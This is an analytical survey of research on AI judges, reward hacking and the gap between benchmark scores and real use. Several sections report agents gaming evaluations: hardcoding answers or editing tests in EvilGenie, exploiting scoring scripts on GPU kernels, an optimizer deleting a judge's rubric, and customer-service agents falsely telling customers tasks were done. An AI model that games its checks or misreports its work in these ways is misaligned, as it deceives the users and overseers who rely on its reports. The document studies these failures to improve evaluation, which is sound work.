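Optimization can also reduce reward hacking if the score that drives selection is harder to game. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a loop called AIDE² that rewrites the code of a research agent. Each version used a visible score to guide its work on a set of programming and machine-learning tasks, and submitted one solution per task. The loop then graded those solutions on hidden data and kept a new version only if its average grade was the highest so far. Over eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

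The team then tested three versions of the agent on GPU kernels, a kind of task not used in selection. As in their earlier study, they counted a kernel as reward hacking when its visible gain did not carry over to training a full model. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for a version from about halfway through the run and 32% for the final one. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

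A plausible explanation is that an agent gets a poor hidden grade if it submits solutions that only look good on the visible score, so selection favors agents that avoid such solutions. The final version's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will determine the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. This version also repaired a faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it. But Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which of the rewrites lowered the rate.

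The test covered only 38 combinations of kernel and model, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of about nine cases, and the final agent led the engineers' version by about three. All three versions also came from a single run. The evidence that ordinary performance improved is broader, because the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside benchmarks.

The agents doing the tasks could not see their grades, but the agent that rewrote those agents could see every grade. If the hidden tests also had flaws, a longer search could have started to exploit those flaws.

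## What the judge can and cannot see

A judge with no bias toward the system can still give a wrong verdict because it lacks evidence. A judge's grounding is the evidence it can access.

Suppose an agent has to refund a customer $80. A judge that reads only the agent's report sees the message "Your refund has been processed", which may be false. A judge that inspects the finished work can check the company's database for an $80 refund to the right card, but the bank may still reject the payment. A judge that measures the effect in the world can find out whether the money arrived.

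A more capable judge could detect that the message contradicts an earlier one. But if a false report reads exactly like a true one, the judge has to accept both at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about whether the refund happened.

### The same model with and without access

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to evidence helps judges. They collected 516 agent runs involving web research, files, databases and office documents. Some judges read only the record of a run, while others could also search the web or inspect a reconstruction of the final state. They scored each judge with F1, which combines the share of its accepted runs that had succeeded with the share of successful runs that it accepted.

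Access raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 64.5 to 77.3 and GPT-5 mini's from 59.0 to 72.4. For comparison, a judge that accepts everything scores 66.7 if half the runs are successes. With access, DeepSeek beat all 13 judges that lacked it, the best of which was Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. GPT-5 mini with access still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without it, so a stronger model can make up for some missing evidence.

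More reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5 mini's score rose to 76.0 with medium reasoning effort but fell back to 73.8 with high effort, and DeepSeek did no better with reasoning turned on.

### Three gates for a signup page

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent the same and varied only the judge. The agent's task was to get more people to sign up through a web page. In each cycle it edited the text, the layout or the steps of the signup process, and a gate either kept the change or restored the previous version.

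The hidden outcome was the number of signups from a fixed group of simulated users. A formula calculated their chance of signing up from four properties of the page: whether it had a clear prompt to sign up, its file size, the number of steps and the text length. The simulator ran on a separate network, and Park and Choi confirmed before each run that the agent could not reach it.

They compared three gates:

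- **Self-report:** the gate accepted any change that the agent described as an improvement.
- **Judge:** a stronger model read the agent's summary, every file in full, the exact edits and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could hurt signups.
- **Outcome:** the gate accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Each gate controlled three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The page started with an average of 33.3 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

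| Gate | Unhelpful changes accepted | Real improvements accepted | Highest signups (average) | Final signups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Of the changes the judge accepted, 44% reduced signups. It also rejected 38% of the real improvements. In one cycle it approved a styled header with a list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It rejected two rewrites because it flagged some of their links as broken, although the rewrites raised signups by 15 and 16. The judge could work out the page's size and word count from the files, but not how much either mattered to the simulated users.

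One run under the self-report gate shows how the damage builds up. The agent first removed two steps from the signup process, and signups rose from 33 to 47. A new headline with a clear prompt to sign up brought them to 95, and removing a verification step brought them to 104. The agent then added text about the product's popularity, an email field on the landing page and a customer's testimonial. All three additions are standard marketing advice, but signups fell to 98, then 97, then 91, while the agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

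Park and Choi also gave the agent a task whose success could be judged from the work itself. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text, and every judge received this list. The same judge model made no errors on this task, but half of the changes that the self-report gate accepted still brought no improvement. In an earlier version of the test, where the judge model received only part of the files, 17% of the changes it accepted had brought no improvement.

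This contrast is good evidence that the judge failed on the first task because it could not see the outcome. But the second task was also simpler, since the judge only had to count requirements, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Limits of the signup experiment

The percentages come from very few decisions. They imply that the judge accepted nine of 18 changes, including four harmful ones, and rejected three of the eight real improvements. Picking nine changes at random would do at least this well about 32% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading the files made the judge better than chance, let alone give a precise error rate. All the runs used the same agent model.

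The outcome gate's perfect record was guaranteed, because it accepted a change only if the signup count rose, and the same count defined an error. The final signup figures are more informative, but each gate had only three runs, so the ranking could change in a larger experiment. In three more runs, the agent saw only whether the outcome gate had accepted each change, without any numbers. The page still reached an average of 110.0 signups, which suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes.

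Real outcomes are also much noisier than simulated ones. The simulator used the same users and the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so luck could not reverse the sign of a result. On a real page where 5% of visitors sign up, a builder would need about 31,000 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. A gate that accepted every apparent gain from a smaller sample would tend to overestimate the gains it accepted, an effect known as the winner's curse.

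Park and Choi chose the formula, and one that rewarded testimonials would have made the judge look better. To support the general pattern, they cite reports that around two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible failed to help, or did harm, in controlled experiments on websites. But a judge of a real page could learn from such experiments which changes tend to work, whereas it could not learn an invented formula from experience. Their experiment may therefore understate what a knowledgeable judge can do.

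They also changed their definition of an error. The draft plan counted only accepted changes that left signups exactly the same, and by that definition no gate made any errors on the first task. The new definition also counts changes that reduced signups. It is more sensible, and they disclose the change, but they made it after writing down their hypotheses.

The signup count was a flawed measure of success. In one run, the agent removed the email confirmation step, and signups rose by 7, so the experiment recorded an improvement. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified signups, which is a sensible objection for a real company. That rejection was counted as one of the judge's three mistakes about real improvements. A builder could reasonably use both gates, with the outcome measure catching changes that only look good and the judge catching changes that raise the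 signup count in an undesirable way.

Park and Choi began the work after a six-week deployment in which an agent loop approved all 57 of its evaluated cycles while traffic and signups stayed flat or at zero.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The main argument for internal judges is that checking work is easier than producing it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the idea to code. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a model points to a suspected bug, a person can much more easily tell whether it is real. If this holds generally, a model can reliably judge work that it could not reliably produce, and an agent can improve with a judge no more capable than itself.

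A sudoku is easy to check because its rules are complete and the finished grid contains all the evidence. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes years to build, though someone can quickly check that it works. A quick look can show whether photos upload, but it is much harder to tell that way whether the site is secure or people will keep using it.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as more answers count as correct, since one is enough, while a judge has to separate correct answers from nearly correct ones. For example, anyone can draw two clearly different networks by giving one an extra line, but deciding whether two large, tangled networks are the same one drawn differently can be much harder. A judge that rejects whatever it can't verify avoids some of this difficulty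 but also rejects good work. Checking also gets harder when the agent optimizes against the judge.

For questions of fact, the judge also has to know the answer or be able to look it up. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the advantage of checking an answer over producing one to how people can recognize a name they couldn't recall. In experiments with invented facts, models showed this advantage only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

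*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers more direct evidence from very difficult mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then marked each step of their own work. Judged against human annotations, all three marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This shows that the models can detect some of their own errors, but they may still miss most of them. A model that gets 60% of its steps right can mark 60% correctly by approving every step. If it approved all the correct steps and caught only a quarter of the wrong ones, it would mark 70% correctly.

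*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that verifying a solution is usually easier than generating one, but that this is now reversing for coding agents. Models can readily generate complex programs, and reliably verifying them has become the harder problem.

### When cheating shows in the code

The strongest evidence for internal judges comes from a setting where they could see almost everything they needed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left most of the tests where the agents could read and edit them. An agent could cheat by storing the expected answers in its program or by changing the tests. Model judges read the problem and the final code, and classified each solution as honest, cheating or a shortcut that would not work in general. People reviewed the solutions that any automated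 method had flagged as possible cheating.

On problems with clear rules, the reviewers found no errors by GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found one by GPT-5, a false alarm, even though some of the code came from an agent that also ran on GPT-5. Hidden tests added little, since three shortcuts passed all of them and four legitimate solutions failed one because they were too slow or missed an unusual case.

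These judges did well, but there was little cheating for them to catch. The 308 solutions included 12 confirmed cases, and the reported rates imply that only about four of those were on problems with clear rules. A judge that misses half of all cheating would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The reviewers also checked only some of the unflagged solutions, so they may have missed some cheating. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with model judges, and that cheating is probably harder to detect in larger programs.

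The two cases that GPT-5 missed also suggest that grounding matters. Both involved a problem with a faulty test. The judge had not seen the tests, so code written to satisfy the faulty one could look like an honest mistake. In another case, Google's Gemini agent rewrote the test script but submitted a correct program. A judge that reads only the final program can't detect the rewrite, but a simple check for changes to the test files caught it.

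Park and Choi consider these results consistent with their own, since the judge did well where the code itself showed the cheating.

### Agents that declare success after failing

An agent's report is weak evidence because agents often claim success when they have failed. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that agents judged their own work successful far more often than a manual check confirmed it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those they told the customer that the task was done.

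False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The chance of being checked may have discouraged false claims, but only one set of tasks allowed such a check, and Advani could not rule out other differences. In a separate set of app-based tasks, the agent reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs that it ended with an explicit verdict. Those runs used much older models.

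Advani then tested whether five model judges could distinguish false successes from real ones. The best reached an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The judges could read the whole conversation, including the results of the agent's actions. Giving them the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not raise the best result. Advani concludes that the judges have the information they need but fail to use it.

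The judges appeared to rely on confident language instead of checking whether the agent had taken the necessary actions, so better evidence may not be enough. They rated honest reports of failure below false claims of success. If a builder used such a judge to choose between versions of an agent, the judge would favor a version that falsely claimed success over one that admitted the same failure.

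Simple text classifiers did much better than the judges, with an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, a classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the classifiers, unlike the judges, had been trained on labeled examples, and their AUC fell to about 0.7 when they were moved between airline and retail tasks. They also looked for patterns in the text without checking the database, so an agent could learn to avoid those patterns. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

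A judge with tools may not act on what it finds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) falsely told judges that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had otherwise got right, even though they could inspect the result themselves.

If a requirement is precise enough, a builder can have code check it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with a grader that used fixed rules to detect forbidden actions. The judge read the grader's source code and every action the agent took, but it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader found. Given the servers' logs as well, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. It had sometimes explained away the agent's behavior, whereas the rules compared each action with a list of forbidden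 actions.

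## Judges that change along with the system

A builder who finds that a judge misses certain errors can improve the judge. Some researchers now automate that step, so the judge changes along with the system it grades. This can keep the judge useful for longer, but it makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

### Why a fixed judge stops helping

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write scientific papers. In one search, they used the same AI reviewer throughout, and the final writer got all 75 of its test papers accepted, so no later version could have scored higher, even with better papers. Yet the reviewer matched human decisions on only 78% of human-written papers. A University of Cambridge news item, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), describes a fixed test as "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". When agents reach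 that ceiling on a coding benchmark, people can write harder problems, but paper writing has no such benchmark, so the only way to raise the ceiling is to use a better judge.

As a system improves, its mistakes become harder to see, so it may need a better judge. In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) revised an agent's prompt and its grader's prompt in alternate rounds so they could tell which revision had caused a change. They made the revisions without answer keys but used a labeled validation set to choose which versions to keep. On financial research questions, the grader's agreement with a reference evaluator about which of two answers was better rose from 67.9% to 75.0%. When the agent stayed fixed, the same process raised agreement only to 68.8%, which suggests that the changing agent supplied useful new examples.

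It is less clear that better grading made the agent better. On spreadsheet tasks, which the benchmark marks by comparing cells with a correct workbook, the agent's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 84.7%, compared with 82.8% for the best rival method, which kept its grader fixed. But DUET's grader barely improved on these tasks, from 71.9% agreement to 72.8%. DUET also slightly beat its rivals when every method used the benchmark's exact evaluator, so some of its lead came from other parts of the method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no human judgments.

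### Criterion drift

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. A system whose outputs are good half the time scores 65%. The builder then improves both the system and the judge, so that 60% of outputs are good and the judge still accepts 90% of good outputs but only 10% of bad ones. The score falls to 58% even though the system got better. If the judge had instead become more lenient, the score could have risen without any improvement in the system.

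This is criterion drift. The judge changes between rounds, so scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. The remedy is to score both versions with the same judge. The new judge would give the old system 50%, which makes the gain 8 points. That comparison still depends on the new judge having the same error rates on both versions' outputs.

Criterion drift can also misdirect a search. If an archive of past versions mixes scores from a lenient judge and a strict one, the search will favor versions that the lenient judge scored.

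### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

Iacob and colleagues released their system in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. "Red Queen" in its name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against other evolving species. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change will help. The Red Queen system uses tests instead of proofs.

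It keeps an archive of versions. Each version contains agents that do the tasks, judges that score the work, and an agent that edits the code of all of them. The search repeats four steps:

1. The system freezes its current judges for a stretch of the search called an epoch. During the epoch it creates new versions by editing old ones, and the frozen judges score them.
2. At the end of the epoch, it tests each judge and its challengers from the archive on an anchor. Paper reviewers have to match human decisions to accept or reject papers, and proof graders have to match human grades. Code reviewers on the main coding benchmark have to sort code changes that passed its tests from ones that failed.
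3. It replaces a judge only if a challenger has a higher cautious estimate of accuracy.
4. After a replacement, it erases every score that depended on the old judge. The new judge scores an old version only if the search returns to it.

The cautious estimate of a judge's accuracy is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the judge's numbers of right and wrong verdicts on the anchor. This penalizes judges tested on few items. A challenger with 8 right verdicts out of 10 gets an estimate of 53%, so it loses to a current judge with 75 out of 100, whose estimate is 67%. But if both have judged the same number of items, the challenger needs only one more right verdict to win. In a July 2026 blog post, Iacob and colleagues wrote that the system promotes a challenger only when they are fairly sure it is better, which overstates what this rule guarantees. The system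 also picks the best of many challengers, so luck can inflate the winner's accuracy on the anchor.

Erasing old scores made a large difference. In a control search that kept them, the rankings of versions before and after a judge was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new judge had little influence. Erasing scores also creates extra work, because the new judge has to score old versions again. To limit this, the system allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, which keeps the total number of records it reprocesses below twice the number of evaluations.

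Freezing the judges prevents criterion drift within an epoch. Scores from different epochs still can't be compared, and the system's score for its best version usually drops after a change of judges, then climbs again. Evidence of progress therefore has to come from separate tests.

### The coding result

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system evolved a code reviewer alongside the coding agent. The benchmark's tests still scored the agent's work, and the reviewer's verdicts provided a second score. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of the tasks kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar search without the reviewer.

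The agents passed 23 and 21 of these tasks, out of only 28, and each agent came from a single search. On Polyglot, an older benchmark, the same comparison gave pass rates of 71.7% and 69.9% on 166 tasks, a difference of three tasks.

The reviewer's contribution is also uncertain. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and the winning coding agent appeared after the third replacement. Every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the benchmark's tests, so their verdicts could have done little to guide the search toward that agent. Work on the reviewer may still have helped the coding agent, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed shared code or both the coding agent and the reviewer.

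The final reviewer was much stricter. On changes that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors. It also accepted fewer of the passing ones, 47% compared with 89%.

### Four reviewers, one set of papers

For paper writing, AI reviewers both guided the search and graded the final result. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four reviewers decided which to accept. The table compares their decisions with the share of human-written papers that each accepted in a separate test. The baseline writer came from a search whose evaluation method stayed fixed.

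| Reviewer | Human-written papers | Baseline writer | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the company Sakana AI | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Published reviewer from the HyperAgents project | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 32% | 10% | 31% |
| Mean | 28.8% | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The mean acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. Finding the best writer took about five times as much computation as finding the baseline, but a Red Queen writer found with about the same computation as the baseline still reached 38.8%. All four reviewers preferred the best writer to the baseline. Excluding the system's own reviewer, the mean still rose from 25.7% to 43.7%. This is good evidence that the papers changed in ways that quite different AI reviewers reward. It doesn't establish that the science improved, because nobody measured how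 much of the development judge's bias the panel shares (λ in Chen and colleagues' model).

The reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same 100 generated papers. Two accepted a larger share of these than of the human-written papers, one accepted a smaller share, and one accepted about the same share. No human experts reviewed the generated papers, so there is no way to tell which reviewer was most accurate.

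The reviewer from the baseline search was the most accurate of the four on human-written papers, matching 88% of the human decisions. It was also by far the most lenient toward generated papers. To correct this kind of leniency, Iacob and colleagues collected generated papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. These rejections counted for a quarter of a reviewer's score, and agreement with human decisions made up the rest. The winning reviewer accepted human-written papers and the Red Queen writers' papers at similar rates, about 30%.

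Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting a bias, but equal rates are the right target only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The reward also counts every rejection of a collected paper as correct, even if the paper deserved acceptance.

### The prover and its own grader

The proof-writing result depends on which graders are included. Three AI graders marked solutions to 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, and a hand-designed pipeline averaged 4.07. But one of the graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader's scores, the prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed pipeline 4.08.

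These averages imply that the system's own grader gave its prover about 4.95 and the human-built pipeline about 4.05, while the other two graders put them almost level. The grader may have shared the prover's errors. It was also the most accurate of the three on a separate set of human-graded proofs, so it may have recognized good solutions that the others missed. Human grades for the 40 solutions could help settle why the graders differed. The averages have standard errors of about 0.4, so even the original lead of 0.26 could easily be chance.

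The July blog post gave the 4.33 without the comparison that leaves out the system's own grader, but it described the gains as narrow and noted that the human-built pipeline produced more fully correct proofs. It had no DeepSWE result and presented the coding gain mainly as a reduction in computation on Polyglot. The revised paper therefore makes a stronger headline claim about coding and a more careful one about proofs.

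### Ten labeled examples, or none

The human-labeled anchors in these experiments contained a hundred or more items, while *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used ten. Its system, Double Ratchet, builds a metric from small detectors, each for one kind of defect. It searches for a combination that agrees with the ten reference items and with a consensus over unlabeled outputs. An anchor held out from the search then serves as an audit.

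Ten items are too few to establish that a metric is accurate. If it gets nine right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The stronger evidence comes from using the metric to guide an agent's development. On programming, database queries and report writing, the agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did when guided by the correct answers or the best available rubric.

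When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards tied to the anchor, the metric stopped detecting anything useful. Even with safeguards, the agent learned to exploit the rubric for reports. An independent judge exposed the exploit, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the comparisons it could decide.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has no labeled examples to guide it. The agent and its judge both revise their procedures while working on a single task. A fixed model compares the old and new judges' reports on the same outputs, and the system adopts the new judge only if the model picks the new judge's report regardless of which report comes first. On 600 office-workflow tasks, 37.0% of the chosen outputs passed the benchmark's checks, compared with 33.7% for a version of the Red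 Queen method without its labeled anchor.

Keeping the judge fixed lowered the result to 35.4%, so the changing judge added only 1.6 points, less than the typical variation between runs. Outside feedback helped much more. Another search method passed 31.8% of tasks without outside feedback and 42.6% with access to the benchmark's own scores. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the same scores were also used to measure the result.

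### The deleted rubric

An optimizer can exploit the way a judge's accuracy is calculated, even with reference labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5. An optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions and kept whichever version came closest to the reference scores. In one round, it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the program that read its answers filled in a 3 for each one. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the optimizer kept the placeholder. A person discovered this during an audit.

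A judge that gives every codebase the same score can have a lower average error than a useful judge. If the reference scores for three codebases are 2, 3 and 4, a judge that gives them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has an average error of 1. A judge that gives all three a 3 has an average error of 0.67, but its scores don't show which codebase is best.

Wahi's later system gives mechanical checks priority over the AI judge. It first uses fixed rules to limit how much a proposed change can edit, scan it for instructions to read files, and check that the prompt's output format is intact. A model called the Teacher then reviews the change. It can reject a change that passed these checks but can't approve one that failed them. The system then applies an approved change, reruns the evaluation, and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

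Agents with access to their own grading code have altered it, so it also matters what each component can access. In Wahi's system, the model that proposes a change can't apply it. Wahi also recommends planting test cases that no honest agent could pass. In early runs, agents found cached answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract test. One case happened to have a nonsensical expected answer, so the perfect score exposed the cheating. Without access to the cached answers, the pass rate was 68.1%.

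Over about 50 rounds, Wahi's checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that passed both the fixed rules and the Teacher but then made performance worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only the human audit caught it. Rerunning the evaluation is the most informative of these checks, but for two sets of contract tasks it still relies on another AI judge to decide what passes.

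Wahi admits that the codebase benchmark has a similar weakness. Engineers scored only 15 of its 54 codebases, and a model calibrated to their scores labeled the other 39. So for most of the benchmark, a judge's "error" is the distance between its scores and another model's. One version of the judge matched 80% of the scores on the 15 codebases used to tune it, but 51.9% across all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If those 15 codebases were the ones the engineers scored, the switch to model-made labels may also explain part of the drop.

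### How far an anchor breaks the circle

An anchor makes a changing judge less circular because the judge can fail the comparison. On DeepSWE, anchor scores also matched performance on new work, in that the code reviewer with the highest anchor score was the only one that rejected most of the coding agent's failing changes. The anchor's examples were code changes written by other AI models, so they probably resembled the work the reviewer had to judge.

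The anchor was less representative for papers because it contained only human-written ones. A reviewer could therefore match 88% of the human decisions and still be far too lenient toward generated papers. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system could measure accuracy on the anchor exactly, every replacement would raise that accuracy. The proof doesn't extend to papers unlike those in the anchor. The researchers acknowledge that judges can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits judges to the distinctions it already makes.

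An anchor can also be wrong. In one of Wahi's loops, a contract that lacked required tax clauses was labeled compliant because of a data error. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the label.

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that checking judges against a fixed human reference stops being meaningful as systems adapt to those judges, and that people need to take part in every evaluation cycle. I think this is too strong for tasks where the human reference still resembles the system's work, as it seems to on DeepSWE. The argument fits paper writing well, because the writer keeps changing while the set of human-written papers stays fixed. Experts would have to review a sample of the latest writer's papers, including some that the latest reviewer rejected, to find out whether that reviewer is still accurate.

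## Test scores compared with results in real use

Even a perfectly accurate judge can establish only how well a system does on the tasks in a test. Real users bring other tasks, often with vaguer instructions and messier data. Two gaps can therefore separate a published score from performance in use:

score − performance in use = (score − true performance on the test) + (true performance on the test − performance in use)

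Suppose an agent scores 80% on a test, experts find that 70% of its answers were right, and it handles 45% of real requests correctly. A perfect judge would close the 10-point gap between the test score and the experts' finding, but not the 25-point gap between the experts' finding and real use. The second gap can also be negative, because an agent that can ask a real customer what they meant may do better in use than on a test that allows no questions.

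### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its change to the code passes automated tests. In March 2026, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how many of these changes the projects would accept. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing who had written them.

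The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided the AI systems' approval rates by it. After that adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. These two differences imply that a little under 60% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged under a quarter of all the AI changes.

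The 68% comes from so few changes that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error doesn't account for this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 30 points, which is still large. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, so they should not have passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were not meant to check for that, but a reader who takes a 60% score to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues is assuming that changes that pass the tests also meet the project's standards.

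A constant gap between automated scores and approval rates would not undermine a claim that one model is better than another. But METR found that automated scores rose about 10 points a year faster than approval rates, which would mean that the tests exaggerate progress as well as ability. The evidence is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available when released, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

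The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after getting comments. METR therefore does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code.

METR replaced tests with maintainers, so it measured mainly the first gap. The tasks were still old issues from well-known projects, and the human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average. Maintainers could accept an agent's changes more or less often when the issue is new and they can reply.

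### A benchmark that grades for merging

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed the benchmark FrontierCode to test whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, one the maintainer requires for merging. Otherwise, its score is a weighted share of the criteria it meets. Programs check how the code behaves, how much of the project it changes, and whether the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as they should. A language model grades more subjective qualities such as readability.

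In one task, the agent had to route all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through it and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so a behavioral test would have passed, but the message would split in two if someone later changed where warnings go. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

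Cognition also trains models, so it is grading its own work along with its competitors'. Its SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, third among the eight models that Cognition compared, but 23.9% on the new version, where it ranked sixth. Kimi K3, the open model that Cognition trained further to build SWE-2, fell just as far, so the drop may not mean that Cognition had fitted SWE-2 to its older benchmark. The table uses figures from the launch of the new benchmark and from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

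| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 44.2% | 5.8 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 23.9% | 17.7% | 6.2 points |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 68.5% | 4.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 21.5% | 5.8 points |

SWE-2 outscores its starting point by about the same margin on every benchmark, including two outside the FrontierCode series. This is decent evidence that Cognition's training improved the model's coding in general.

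FrontierCode still only predicts what a maintainer would decide. METR's maintainers approved 68% of changes that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer of the same project might well have chosen different blocking criteria. Outsiders also can't inspect the tasks, which Cognition keeps private so that models don't train on them. The research group Epoch AI rates FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info". And since all the tasks come from open-source projects, even a perfect score wouldn't establish how well an agent works on a company's private code.

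### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers test for the second gap through external validation, which means testing a prediction model on patients from hospitals whose data its developers did not use. The usual cautionary example is a model from Epic, an American maker of hospital record software. It warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

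Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model had an AUC of 0.63 when tested on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model.

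Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert threshold would let a hospital trade missed cases against false alarms, but it can't raise the AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could raise the AUC. The health news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals retrain it this way.

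Michigan's patients differed from those Epic had used, and the two teams defined sepsis differently, so they disagreed about which predictions were right. Both differences probably contributed to the disappointing result. STAT also reported that the original model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could look accurate by following their judgment without giving them any useful warning.

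The equivalent test for an agent would be a trial at a company whose requests were not used to build or tune it. One such trial would be informative but limited to a single company, as the Michigan study was limited to a single hospital system.

### Developers who felt faster

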